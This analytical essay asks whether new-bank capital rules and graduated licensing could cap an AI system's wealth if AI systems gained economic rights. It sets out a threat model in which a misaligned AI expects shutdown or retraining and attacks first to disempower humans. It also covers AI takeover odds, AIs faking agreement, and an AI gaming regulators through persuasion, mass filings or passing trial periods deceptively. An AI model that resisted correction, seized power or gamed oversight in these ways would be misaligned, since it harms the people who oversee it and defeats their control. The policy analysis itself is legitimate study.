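# New-bank limits and graduated licensing as models for capping an AI's wealth and activity

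## Staged limits and the proposal to give AI systems economic rights

A staged limit is a restriction on a newcomer that loosens in set steps as the newcomer meets stated conditions. New banks, novice drivers and trainee doctors start under one. Over the past few years, a handful of lawyers and philosophers have proposed giving AI systems economic rights, meaning the legal power to own property, make contracts and bring claims in their own name, and some of them would grant those rights gradually. No legal system has tried this. Staged limits for banks, drivers and doctors have been used for decades, so they are an obvious place to look for a template.

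All three regimes address the same problem. A newcomer has no track record and can build one only by lending money, driving a car or treating patients, any of which may hurt someone. Regulators would admit nobody if they required a record first, and admitting everyone at full scale would reveal the bad entrants only after they had done harm. They therefore let newcomers act under supervision, at a scale where most mistakes are survivable. How much a record shows depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which something could have gone wrong, so a bank with a spotless first year but only ten loans has shown very little.

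Any staged limit has five parts: a test for entry, a cap on what the entrant may do, a way to observe the entrant, a step up to a looser stage, and a step down to a tighter one.

| Part | New bank | Novice driver | Trainee doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Regulators vet the business plan, the managers and the starting capital | Passes an eyesight check and a test on the rules of the road | Earns a medical degree and passes examinations |
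| Cap | Holds more capital for each dollar of assets than an established bank | May not drive alone; later, may not drive alone late at night or with a car full of teenagers | Treats patients only under a senior doctor's responsibility |
| Observation | Examiners look at the books more closely | A parent or instructor rides along, and later the police are on the road | Senior doctors review and grade the work |
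| Step-up | Extra supervision ends after a set period in good order | Months on the permit, practice hours and a road test | The training programme promotes the trainee year by year |
| Step-down | Regulators prolong the period, or order more capital or slower growth | A traffic offence prolongs the stage or costs the driver the licence | The trainee repeats a year or leaves |

A step-down works only if the authority can find the entrant, can take something away from it, and has not let it grow too large for that to be practical. Banks, teenagers and junior doctors are easy to find and hard to copy, but an AI system may be hard to find and easy to copy.

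### What an AI may own today

The current cap for an AI holder (the AI system that would have the rights, or the legal entity standing for it) is zero. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, explain that an AI system today has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is, and belongs to whoever created it. The owner may copy, alter or delete it. If an AI makes a deal with someone, that person can break it without penalty, and if the person does pay, the owner can keep the money.

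Attempts to change this have mostly failed. Brensing (2026) recounts in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland refused to accept an AI system called DABUS as an inventor because they held that only a natural person can be one. The European Parliament's 2017 idea of a status for "electronic persons" also failed, partly because critics feared that companies would use it to shift their own liability onto machines. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI.

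In 2016 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American statutes on limited liability companies never explicitly require a human being, so an autonomous system could in theory run its own company. Lynn LoPucki replied the next year that such companies would help people escape responsibility and hide illegal business, and urged legislatures to close the gap. According to Brensing, no jurisdiction has yet passed a law aimed specifically at companies set up by algorithms.

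### The argument that rights make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein think the present arrangement is dangerous. They argue from human safety and take no view on whether an AI is conscious or deserves anything.

They have a particular kind of AI in mind. Its goals differ somewhat from its owner's, it can plan around what other people will do, and it has roughly human-level power, enough to do enormous harm but not enough to be sure of winning a fight. The owner of such a system will want to shut it down or retrain it, since a replacement with better-matched goals is worth more. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to move first. In the model each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and gets on with its own goals. The payoffs, with the AIs' number first in each cell, are these:

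| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving the humans alone. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for the humans, so both attack and get a total of 2,000 when they could have had 6,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the figures are schematic, so only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein concede that one could model the situation differently, for instance as a game of chicken.

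Threatening to punish an AI for misbehaving doesn't work if it already expects deletion, because it has nothing further to lose. A right not to be deleted helps only a little. Suppose humans stop short of destroying AIs and merely exploit them, which shifts 1,500 from the humans to the AIs in the outcome where only the humans are hostile. The AIs now get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and the humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so there is a kind of peace. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this fix fails. The AIs need at least 1,000 to be willing to obey, which leaves the humans at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so no transfer satisfies both sides.

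Trade does better because it creates value instead of moving it around. In a single sale without a court, the buyer does best by taking the goods and keeping the money, and the seller does best by taking the money and keeping the goods, so nobody deals and each side is left with 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, both sides perform and each ends up with 3. Humans and AIs cannot make an enforceable contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to sue in. But they can make contracts for a vaccine or a month of computing time, which are small enough for an ordinary court to enforce and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades at 3 apiece, each side has 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would have brought. AIs would also need property rights, or somebody could seize the proceeds. And they would need tort claims, the right to sue over injury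 and damage, or the humans' offers would amount to threats.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would in general just raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if discounting is mild. If the AI values each trade at a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. For a less patient AI, trade never becomes the better choice, no matter how many trades lie ahead. The threshold is as schematic as the payoffs, but the result does depend on patience. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after the rights are in place, so either side should still attack if it expects an attack. The rights make the good outcome possible and give both sides a reason to expect it.

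They also cite evidence from human affairs. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are suggestive, but they concern people who could not copy themselves or double their abilities in a year, and who mostly lived under a common state.

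### The fear that the AI outgrows the bargain

The obvious objection to giving AIs property rights is that they could get rich and buy chips, influence and weapons. Salib and Goldstein devote a whole part of their article to this objection. They argue that rights make little difference for low-power AIs, which humans can reliably control, or for high-power AIs, which could overrun humanity with almost no losses. Rights raise the danger only when an AI starts between these levels, uses its rights to become stronger, and gets so strong that it no longer fears a fight or gains anything from trade.

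Their own example of a war shows how the bargain can shift well before that. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting. Both therefore do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent. If the AI grows until it would win nine times out of ten, it can expect 72 percent from war and has no reason to accept a settlement that leaves humans more than 28 percent. Peace is still possible, but an even split no longer secures it, and humans who see this coming have a reason to strike while the odds are even.

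The gains from trade may also end. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse at the job than you are. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would give up $500 of work to do them, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. A vastly superior AI might hire humans for the same reason. They admit that this fails if the AI runs short of something humans need to live, such as energy.

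The proposal to give AI systems economic rights would restrict how an AI uses its wealth, but not how much it can hold. Courts would recognise an AI's contracts and property only while it refrained from spending its resources on becoming more dangerous. It could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence. It might have to log its use of computing power and share copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It would also have no right to improve itself, to reproduce or to keep comprehensive secrets from humans. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, because violations will often cause no immediate harm. Bank supervision works similarly, since examiners act on thin capital before any depositor has lost money.

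They also do not break the grant into stages. They say it should happen before AIs reach moderate power at the latest, and preferably as soon as AIs can use the rights to their own benefit. The closest they come to a stage is a comparison with children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states. They worry little about granting rights too early, because they expect that people would quickly unite to override those rights after a frightening attack by an AI. That may be so, but an AI that gained a slightly larger share of the world's data centres each year would never cause the alarm their argument relies on.

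A cap on wealth or income would provide a check before any shock occurs, but in the proposal's model it also weakens the AI's reason to keep the peace. If a cap cuts the AI's gain from each trade from 3 to 1, it takes 5,001 trades, rather than 1,667, for peace to be worth more to the AI than a surprise attack. The cap also makes an attack less likely to succeed, because a poorer AI has less to fight with. Whether capping helps depends on which effect is larger and on whether the AI expects the cap to rise. A permanent low cap looks like the worst version. A low cap with a believable promise of a higher one keeps much of the value of future trade while limiting what the AI could do with its money now.

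### The case against touching an AI's property

Some advocates of AI rights base their case on the security of ownership itself. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi asks why the other American states do not seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else's property would then look unsafe and the economy would collapse. He thinks AIs that own property would reason the same way about robbing humans, since each would wonder whether it was next.

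Assadi says his argument differs from Salib and Goldstein's in two ways. It does not need AIs to want human labour, because robbing idle human shareholders would still frighten every other owner. He also expects rights to improve the AIs themselves, because a company whose AI can demand wages must build one that chooses to pay back the cost of its training. He acknowledges that the argument needs many AIs that cannot coordinate perfectly, and a rise slow enough for them to become entangled in human institutions. He puts the chance of a runaway feedback loop in AI software, which might leave a single system with nobody to fear, at 5–10 percent.

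Guive Assadi does not discuss caps, but his reasoning counts against careless ones. A cap that applies only to AI owners singles them out as a class, and he warns that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" a natural line of conflict. If governments can lower the cap whenever they like, each election could put an AI's savings at risk. Still, his examples leave room for limits. He considers Nordic property extremely secure, though Nordic governments tax heavily. Owners can live with a burden they can predict, and a cap with published conditions for raising it is closer to a tax schedule than to confiscation. If the cap stops one AI from buying up its rivals, it also protects the many separate owners that his argument depends on.

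### Proposals to grant rights in steps

A few writers want AI systems to gain economic rights gradually. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that training an AI under threat of deletion teaches it to fake agreement, and she proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" instead. AIs would have a right to continued existence, with deletion a crime, and would own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. She expects AIs to gain rights and face fewer constraints gradually, as both sides show they can be trusted. Graduated licensing, by contrast, assesses only the learner. If Sekatskaya is right about AIs, the humans' record matters too, because an AI that doubts it will receive the promised rights has little reason to behave while it waits.

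She leaves the exact terms to public debate, and the two rights she starts with are hard to grant in stages. She calls the property rights unalienable, in the same sense as a person's right to bodily integrity. If an authority cannot take back the computing resources of an AI that misbehaves, it can raise the AI's limits but has little power to lower them. One solution could be to guarantee a small core of these resources, enough for the system to go on existing, and grant everything above it in stages.

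Brensing, an independent researcher, instead starts with human control. His AI would act through an operating company with a defined purpose, under a holding company that a human controls. The holding company would keep the formal liability, a veto and the power to shut the system down. As the AI built trust by demonstrating accountability, it would gain more freedom to act. He points out that the law already varies rights by age and liability rules by type of company. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in preparation. He also grants that withdrawing legal personhood causes disruption, because by then the entity has contracts, property claims and precedents. This is a good reason to keep early stages small, since moving an AI back to a lower stage also affects its customers and creditors.

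The veto creates a different problem because the peace Salib and Goldstein envision depends on an AI being able to keep what it earns, and a human who can shut the company down for any reason can also take the earnings. An AI in that position still faces the original dilemma, even though it has a company. A staged limit could be a compromise between Sekatskaya's version, which is hard to reverse, and Brensing's, which is hard to rely on. This could work if the authority may tighten the limit only on grounds published beforehand, and if the AI holder can challenge the decision before someone other than its owner.

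## Tying size to capital: the rules for a new American bank

American regulators tie a new bank's maximum size to its owners' money instead of setting it in dollars. For its first three years, a newly chartered (de novo) bank must hold core capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets. Core capital, which regulators call Tier 1, is roughly what shareholders have paid in plus the profits kept in the bank, minus its losses. This money absorbs loan losses first, so depositors and the public fund that insures them are safe until it runs out.

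### Getting in without a record

A new bank needs a charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks. To take insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Because a new bank has no record as an insured institution, its success depends largely on its managers, capital and business plan, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance Applications Procedures Manual* (2019).

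The FDIC judges a new bank partly by its managers' records. It expects the proposed chief executive to have performed well as an executive at a bank of similar size, complexity and risk. Directors, senior officers and anyone buying 10 percent or more of the shares submit fingerprints and a financial history. Applications run into trouble when a key candidate contributed to an earlier bank's failure, or went bankrupt and caused losses to insured banks. An AI holder would have no managers whose records the regulator could assess, unless it counted the AI's developer or guarantor.

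The FDIC's *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2025), a handbook for people starting banks, describes what the three-year business plan should contain. Organisers project the balance sheet, income and capital quarter by quarter, and explain every assumption. They also estimate the effect of adverse interest rate moves, cost overruns and growth that differs from the forecast. An FDIC examiner then interviews the organisers, tests whether the projections are realistic, and may ask other local bankers about the market. Supervisors can later compare the bank with its plan, while it still has little history.

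The FDIC uses each new bank's plan to work out how much starting capital it needs, rather than setting a standard dollar amount. The organisers must have the money in escrow before the bank opens.

Until this summer, the FDIC aimed to decide on an application within four months of its staff judging it substantially complete. Under the FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), announced on August 10, an applicant that meets the requirements receives a "contingent authorization" within 120 days of the FDIC receiving its application and an approval within the next 12 months.

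The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the FDIC's process for applications received after August 15. The FDIC acknowledges the application within three business days. Within 30 days its staff review the documents, request anything missing and start background checks. They interview the organisers by day 90 and, if warranted, issue a contingent authorization by day 120 with a list of conditions for opening. Over the following year the organisers finish raising capital and complete their contracts, leases and internal policies, and the staff review this work. Examiners visit again about 30 days before the planned opening, which must happen within 18 months of the contingent authorization.

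A contingent authorization does not permit the bank to take deposits, and the FDIC can still refuse final approval, but it lets organisers learn where they stand before they finish raising money. Davis Polk stresses that the FDIC has not relaxed its standards. The firm also notes that the FDIC has not explained what it will do with an applicant that falls short on day 120. The OCC returns incomplete filings and denies those that miss its standards, whereas an FDIC application might stay pending.

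The agencies changed course because hardly anyone was applying. From 2011 through 2014, the OCC received fewer than four charter applications a year on average. The OCC (2026) counts 40 in the past 18 months, including some for trust banks, and reports the opening of the first new full-service national bank in five years. With so few entrants, even a well-designed staged limit produces almost no track records.

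### Three years under conditions

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of De Novo State Member Banks* (2020), supervisory letter SR 20-16, contains the most detailed published schedule, which applies to state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System.

Examiners make a targeted visit within six months of a new bank's opening. They look mainly at management and risk controls, compare the results so far with the bank's plan, and generally give no rating. A full examination follows within 12 months of opening, and the bank then stays on a 12-month cycle. After three years of operation and three full examinations, it can move to the ordinary schedule, which allows small, well-run banks to go longer between examinations.

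Full examinations end in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A new bank should generally receive two consecutive ratings of 1 or 2 before it pays its owners a dividend. The second full examination normally comes in the second year, so owners wait roughly that long. The FDIC advises organisers not to count on any dividend in the first three years.

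The Federal Reserve also expects a new bank to consult it before appointing a director or senior executive, and encourages an annual outside audit. The bank needs the Federal Reserve Board's approval before it departs from its plan in a way that changes the scope of its business. If the leverage ratio (core capital divided by total assets) falls below 8 percent, the local Reserve Bank consults the Board's staff. Examiners also closely review any bank that stays above 8 percent only because investors keep adding money, since those investors may stop.

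The 8 percent capital condition ends after three years, while permission to pay dividends depends on examiners' findings. A bank that made very few loans is therefore released from the capital condition at the same age as one that made thousands. Supervisors have some protection against this, since the FDIC can attach special conditions for as long as it thinks necessary, and poorly rated banks follow a separate examination schedule whatever their age.

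When a sound holding company with more than $3 billion in assets owns a new bank, the Reserve Bank may examine the bank less often. The bank must still meet the capital standard, so it gets no extra room to grow. A regulator could likewise inspect an AI holder with a wealthy guarantor less often without raising the holder's cap.

The FDIC kept the 8 percent minimum when it revised its handbook in October 2025, and as of March 2026 the Federal Reserve had not changed its 2020 letter. The FDIC's sample order requires a ratio of "not less than 8 percent" for three years, and the agency asks for more when a proposal carries unusual risk or has novel features. It can also add requirements that weight each asset by its risk. The FDIC publishes every order, so anyone can look up the ratio a particular bank must hold. A company run by an AI would clearly count as novel, so 8 percent is probably too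 low a starting point for one.

### Why the ratio caps growth

The condition is that capital divided by assets must be at least 0.08. Turned around, it gives a ceiling on size:

maximum assets = core capital ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 × core capital

Suppose the organisers plan to have $250 million of assets in year three. At 8 percent of assets, they need $20 million of capital. New banks usually lose money at first because they have to pay for staff and premises while few loans are earning interest. If this one loses $4 million, its capital falls to $16 million and the ceiling on its assets falls to $200 million. The table shows how further events affect the same bank.

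| Event | Core capital | Largest permitted size |
|---|---|---|
| Owners put in the money | $20 million | $250 million |
| The bank loses $4 million starting up | $16 million | $200 million |
| Then it loses $2 million more on bad loans | $14 million | $175 million |
| Or instead it earns $2 million and keeps it | $18 million | $225 million |

The $4 million loss reduces the assets the bank can hold by $50 million. To reach $250 million in assets, the organisers have to raise $24 million at the start. The FDIC expects them to plan for this, since the initial capital must keep the ratio of capital to assets at 8 percent for three years, and the plan may not assume that the bank will raise more money during that time.

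The limit also tightens automatically when the bank loses money. If the bank is at its $200 million ceiling and writes off $2 million of loans, it has $198 million of assets but is allowed only $175 million. It must shrink by $23 million or raise about $1.8 million of new capital. This reduction is faster than a disciplinary one because an examiner does not have to prove that anyone behaved badly.

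The capital ratio depends on the bank admitting its losses. Every $1 million of bad loans that managers keep on the books at full value lets the bank hold $12.5 million more in assets than it should. Managers close to the limit have the most to gain from optimistic accounting, so regulators combine the ratio with outside audits, frequent examinations and a required allowance for loans likely to fail.

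The ratio also limits how fast a bank can grow. A bank at its ceiling that raises no new money from investors can grow only as fast as its profits add to its capital. With capital at 8 percent of assets, a bank that earns 1 percent of its assets in a year and pays no dividends increases its capital by one eighth, so its assets can grow by 12.5 percent. Under the 4 percent minimum in the general capital rules, the same bank at its limit could grow by 25 percent. Paying out half the profit would halve the growth in either case. The restriction on dividends also protects depositors by keeping capital in the bank.

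The ratio doesn't account for how risky the assets are or how experienced the managers are. A bank needs the same $16 million of capital to hold $200 million of Treasury bills as to hold $200 million of loans to property developers. If its owners add $10 million, the ceiling on its assets rises by $125 million overnight, even though the managers are no more experienced than before. Regulators therefore also use the business plan to limit a well-funded new bank that wants to grow quickly.

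### Outgrowing the plan

For its first three years, a new bank must operate within the business plan it submitted. The FDIC's standard conditions require it to notify its federal supervisor before any major departure from the plan, and the FDIC may require prior approval if the bank is complex or unusually risky. Major departures include entering a new region, opening extra branches, selling new products, relying on new outside partners, and growing well above or below the plan's projections. A bank that raises $40 million and plans for $250 million of assets therefore cannot go straight to $500 million, even though its capital would support that size.

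American Banker, a trade newspaper, collected bankers' complaints about how this works in practice, at a time when the de novo period still ran for seven years and regulators were recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. In some cases supervisors capped young banks' growth at between 10 and 25 percent a year. After three years, a $100 million bank would reach $133 million at 10 percent a year and $195 million at 25 percent.

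Several banks told the newspaper that they waited almost a year for permission to amend a plan. Jeff Wilkinson, who ran the five-year-old Pioneer Bank in Texas, attributed the delays to cases that needed a signature in Washington. Banks that kept growing while they waited risked breaking the plan they were trying to change. Walter Moeling, a lawyer for banks, had a client that waited more than a year to open a branch. Even so, most of the bankers accepted the principle. Wilkinson was "OK with the process" but wanted published expectations and a timetable.

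Their supervisors had reasons for caution. Michael Stevens of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, told the newspaper that banks chartered since 2000 made up about 29 percent of the failures since 2008. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all banks were that young. More specifically, many new banks failed after departing from an approved plan. Moeling added that regulators are naturally suspicious of a bank growing by 25 percent a year while everyone around it grows by 2 percent. Such growth often means that a bank is lending to borrowers its competitors have turned down, and those loans take a few years to go bad.

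Another banker in the same article, Bruce Page of Intracoastal Bank in Florida, had an easier time. He phoned his examiners regularly instead of waiting for the annual visit, and an FDIC regional supervisor stepped in to speed up his plan in Washington. This may have been a sensible use of discretion, since frequent contact gives examiners more information. But it also shows that an entrant can improve its position by being good at dealing with its supervisor. Regulators should worry about that more with an AI holder, which might be very persuasive and could keep contacting them indefinitely.

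### The request to phase capital in

Community bankers would like to raise capital more slowly. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the main American trade group for small banks, calls raising capital the biggest obstacle to starting a bank. Its *De Novo Community Bank Formation* puts the amount the FDIC looks for at $15 million to $30 million, far more than before 2008. At a capital-to-assets ratio of 8 percent, those sums would support banks with roughly $190 million to $375 million of assets.

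ICBA's complaint is mostly about timing. The bank must have capital on its first day equal to 8 percent of the assets it expects to hold three years later. For most of those three years, its capital is therefore well above 8 percent of its actual assets, and the excess sits idle. If our example bank has $20 million of capital and only $100 million of assets, a profit of 1 percent of assets gives its owners a 5 percent return. At $250 million of assets, the same profit rate gives them 12.5 percent. This gives the owners a strong reason to push the bank towards its ceiling, which regulators presumably do not want. ICBA asks for more freedom to pay dividends so that slower-growing banks can avoid what it calls "forced growth".

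It proposes a requirement of 6 percent on the first day, 7 percent at the start of the second year and 8 percent at the start of the third. If the percentages apply to the projected $250 million, the organisers need $15 million to open, $17.5 million a year later and $20 million a year after that. Opening becomes $5 million cheaper, but the bank must then raise the other $5 million within two years, plus $4 million to replace its start-up losses. It would have to ask investors for this $9 million when it had only losses to show them.

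This is the supervisors' objection in concrete form, and it explains why the FDIC wants all the money up front. A staged limit that starts loose and tightens is also odd, since supervisors know least about a bank on its first day. But the proposal is less reckless than it sounds, because a new bank is small. If our bank opened with $15 million of capital, lost $4 million, and had $80 million of assets at the end of its first year, its ratio would still be well above 8 percent. The danger comes in the third year, if the new money does not arrive. Supervisors could then stop the bank growing, which would be unpleasant for its owners but fairly safe for depositors.

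The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law in July 2026 without the president's signature, according to the trade group ICBA's *Housing bill with community bank reg relief title becomes law* (2026). The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the act authorises the banking agencies to write rules giving qualifying community banks two years to meet the federal capital requirements. New banks may also ask to depart from their approved plans during their first two years, and the agency must act on the request. The act also requires the agencies to streamline applications, and Banking Dive reported that the FDIC described its two-phase procedure as generally consistent with that requirement.

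The 8 percent expectation remains until the agencies use this power. In late August, Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, described the agencies as starting to put the act into effect, with new rules to replace the existing ones over time. S&P Global thought the phase-in might matter more to would-be founders than anything else in the bill. It also quoted Brian Gardner, a policy strategist at the investment bank Stifel, who expected start-ups to be able to change business models "without pre-approval". That looks too strong, since a bank must still submit a request and a regulator must answer it.

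The scheme seems to be a temporary experiment, since the current act appears to cover only banks that become insured between 2026 and the end of 2028. According to the House Rules Committee's *Comparative Print* of the Main Street Capital Access Act, a bill now in the House, the bill would remove the closing date and make the scheme permanent, unless the agencies found in the first half of 2031 that it had significantly harmed the safety of the banks using it. Banks already in the scheme would keep their terms even then. This is a sensible way to loosen a limit on newcomers, because it sets a date for judging the results and protects existing entrants if the results are bad. An AI holder deciding whether to trust a promise of future rights would value that protection most.

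The bill would also cut a 180-day period to 90 days, apparently the time regulators have to answer a request to change a plan. An earlier version gave them 30 days and approved the request automatically if they didn't answer. Automatic approval protects entrants from the year-long waits described above, but it makes the limit depend on whether the regulator has enough staff to answer in time. That might be tolerable with a few dozen new banks a year, but it would be dangerous with AI holders, which could file thousands of requests at once and wait for the deadline to pass.

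### Carrying the ratio over to an AI holder

A lawmaker could copy the bank rule almost word for word. An AI holder would put up capital, or a bond (money set aside to pay for harm it causes), and could then take on assets and obligations up to a fixed multiple of it. The rule would be easy to state, would tighten after losses, and would leave the AI with something to lose.

The ratio would hardly work as a cap on wealth, however. A bank is large mainly because it borrows from depositors, and the ratio limits how much it can borrow against its owners' money. An AI with no debts would have a ratio of 100 percent, whether it owned a thousand dollars or a billion. The AI that Salib and Goldstein's critics fear, one that grows rich through honest trade, would never come near the limit. If it doubled its capital every six months, it would be 64 times richer after three years, and the rule would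 still let it control assets worth 12.5 times its capital.

The ratio is also a poor measure of many kinds of harm. A bank that lends $1 million can lose about $1 million on the loan, so its assets are a fair guide to its possible losses. An AI that earns $1 million running a hospital's software could cause far more than $1 million in damage. A useful ratio would compare the bond with the harm the AI could plausibly do, but there is no accounting standard for measuring that harm.

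The business plan carries over better, because it restrains growth however the entrant funds it. An AI holder could file a forecast of its income, holdings and lines of business, and the authority could review any growth far outside it. The AI could try to avoid review by filing an inflated forecast. Banks have little to gain from doing this, because every extra $1 million of planned assets requires another $80,000 of capital before opening. If the size of an AI's bond depended on its forecast, it too would have to put up more money for more room to grow.

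## Deciding how long limits last: when new banks fail

A new bank's capital condition, business plan and yearly examinations all run for about three years. The FDIC extended this period to seven years in 2009, when young banks were failing in large numbers, and returned it to three in 2016, when very few new banks were opening. Economists have studied both the failures and the lack of new banks. Their work matters for any limit that expires with time, because a newcomer's weaknesses may take longer to appear than the limit lasts.

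### From three years to seven and back

In August 2009, the FDIC (2009) told the state banks it supervises that the extra supervision of new banks would now last seven years. Banks less than seven years old were overrepresented among the failures of 2008 and 2009, and most of those banks failed in their fourth to seventh years, after the old limits ended.

The FDIC said the troubled young banks had several things in common, including fast growth, reliance on funding that could be withdrawn quickly, departures from their approved plans, and "unseasoned" loans, which were too recent for the borrowers' problems to have appeared. Under the new rules, a young bank kept the higher capital requirement and the yearly examination through its seventh year. It also had to file a new business plan for years four to seven, and it needed the FDIC's approval for any major change of plan, which had previously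 required only written notice.

The longer schedule also covered banks that were already open. A five-year-old bank that had moved to less frequent examinations went back to yearly ones, regardless of its record. A regulator may need that power when it discovers that a whole class of entrants is riskier than it thought. But an AI holder would have reason to fear that power, because its good conduct would not protect it.

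In *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing*, Eberley and Pearce (2016), who ran the FDIC's supervision divisions, asked its board to cancel the extension. They argued that the FDIC had since tightened its capital and liquidity rules for every bank and improved its supervision of new ones. They also argued that the industry had recovered, with the number of banks on the FDIC's problem list falling from 884 at the end of 2010 to 203 in September 2015. They noted in a footnote that in August 2009 about 13 percent of banks in their first seven years had one of the two worst examination ratings, compared with 11 percent of community banks generally. Examiners had therefore rated young banks only slightly worse than community banks generally, even though young banks were failing disproportionately at the time.

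When the FDIC (2016) announced the return to three years, its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said that new banks serve communities that larger institutions may overlook. ICBA (2016) welcomed the decision but complained that regulators had approved only two new banks since 2011.

The FDIC argued that stricter rules for all banks had made a long separate period for new banks unnecessary. It did not claim that new banks had begun to mature sooner. The argument is fair for capital but weaker for unseasoned loans, because stricter rules don't give a two-year-old loan a longer repayment record.

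### The ages at which new banks fail

The fullest evidence on timing comes from *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?* (DeYoung 2000), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. DeYoung followed 1,664 American banks, nearly all of those that opened between 1980 and 1985, for about 14 years. He compared them with 2,047 small banks in the same markets that were at least 20 years old, had less than $100 million in assets, and held capital worth at least 6 percent of those assets. He counted a bank as failed if regulators declared it insolvent, if it needed official help to avoid insolvency, or if another bank bought it soon after its net worth fell below 1 percent of its assets.

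Over the period, 23 percent of the new banks failed, 46 percent were bought by other banks, and 31 percent survived. Of the established banks, 8 percent failed, 39 percent were bought, and 52 percent survived.

Those totals hide when the risk was highest, and some banks still open after 14 years would fail later. To deal with both problems, DeYoung used a split-population duration model. An ordinary duration model treats banks like light bulbs: every one will fail eventually, and the only question is when. The split-population version allows for banks that never fail. It estimates δ, the probability that a bank ever fails, together with S(t), the probability that a bank which does eventually fail is still open after t quarters. A bank that failed in quarter t enters the calculation as

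δ × f(t)

where f(t) is the probability that an eventual failure happens at that moment. A bank that was still open, or that someone had bought, enters as

(1 − δ) + δ × S(t)

because it may be a bank that never fails or one that hasn't failed yet. DeYoung then looked for the values that made the history he observed most likely. For the timing he used a curve called the log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (λt)^p), where λ governs how soon failures come and p how tightly they bunch together. With this curve the failure rate, meaning the chance that a bank which has lasted this long fails now, can climb to a peak and then fall. He also let δ and λ vary with each bank's early finances and its local market.

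He estimated that 27 to 30 percent of the new banks would eventually fail, compared with about 11 percent of the established ones. The new banks' failure rate stayed close to zero for two years and below the established banks' rate until the new banks were nearly five years old. It peaked when they were about nine, at twice the established banks' peak, and then declined towards the established banks' long-run rate. He summarized the results by saying that a new bank is as likely to fail as an established one after about four years and twice as likely after about eight.

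DeYoung's peak failure rates, 10 percent a quarter for new banks and 5 percent for established ones, make sense only for the minority of banks that, in his model, eventually fail. He describes them as shares of all the banks still open, but at 10 percent a quarter a third of new banks would fail within a year, and only 23 percent of his new banks failed in 14 years. New banks are more than twice as likely to belong to that minority, so comparing the two curves understates their risk. If every bank is counted, his estimates make a new bank more likely to fail than an established one from shortly after its third birthday, which is when its limits now end.

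His estimates also imply how many of the eventual failures had happened by a given age:

| Years since the bank entered the study | New banks | Established banks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 19% | 32% |
| 7 | 52% | 54% |
| 10 | 85% | 76% |

A three-year limit would have expired before 98 percent of the new banks' failures, and a seven-year limit before about half. The exact shares depend on the smooth curve fitted to the data. Early supervision could also have helped prevent later failures, because a bank that failed in its sixth year might have made the loans that caused its failure in its second, when examiners were still visiting often.

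### How a weak bank passes its early examinations

DeYoung's *Birth, growth, and life or death of newly chartered banks* had explained the mechanism a year earlier. A new bank opens with much more capital than its size requires. It typically loses money for about 18 months while its assets grow by around 20 percent a year. The losses reduce its capital and the growth adds assets, so by the end of the third year its ratio of capital to assets has fallen to an ordinary level. Its profits take about ten years to catch up with those of older banks. A three-year-old bank therefore has no more protection against losses than older banks do, and less income to replace what it loses.

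A new bank's loans also look better than they are. Almost none are bad in the first year, because the bank has only just checked that the borrowers could pay. Some borrowers then run into trouble, and after three years the share of problem loans is slightly higher than at established banks.

Growth makes bad lending even slower to show. Suppose that 4 percent of a bank's loans go bad, always in the third year of the loan, and that the bank lends $50 million in its first year, $75 million in its second and $112.5 million in its third. At the end of year three, $2 million of loans have gone bad out of $237.5 million, or 0.8 percent, and the bank looks excellent to an examiner. Faster growth would have made that percentage even lower. Another $7.5 million of loans already on the books will go bad over the next two years, after the limits have ended.

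An AI holder could pass a trial period in the same way. If it sells software, guarantees or long supply contracts, it may finish three years without a complaint because no customer has yet had reason to complain. An authority could guard against this by ending each stage only when most of the commitments the AI made during it have ended. A stage would then last longer for an AI that guarantees a bridge than for one that sells illustrations.

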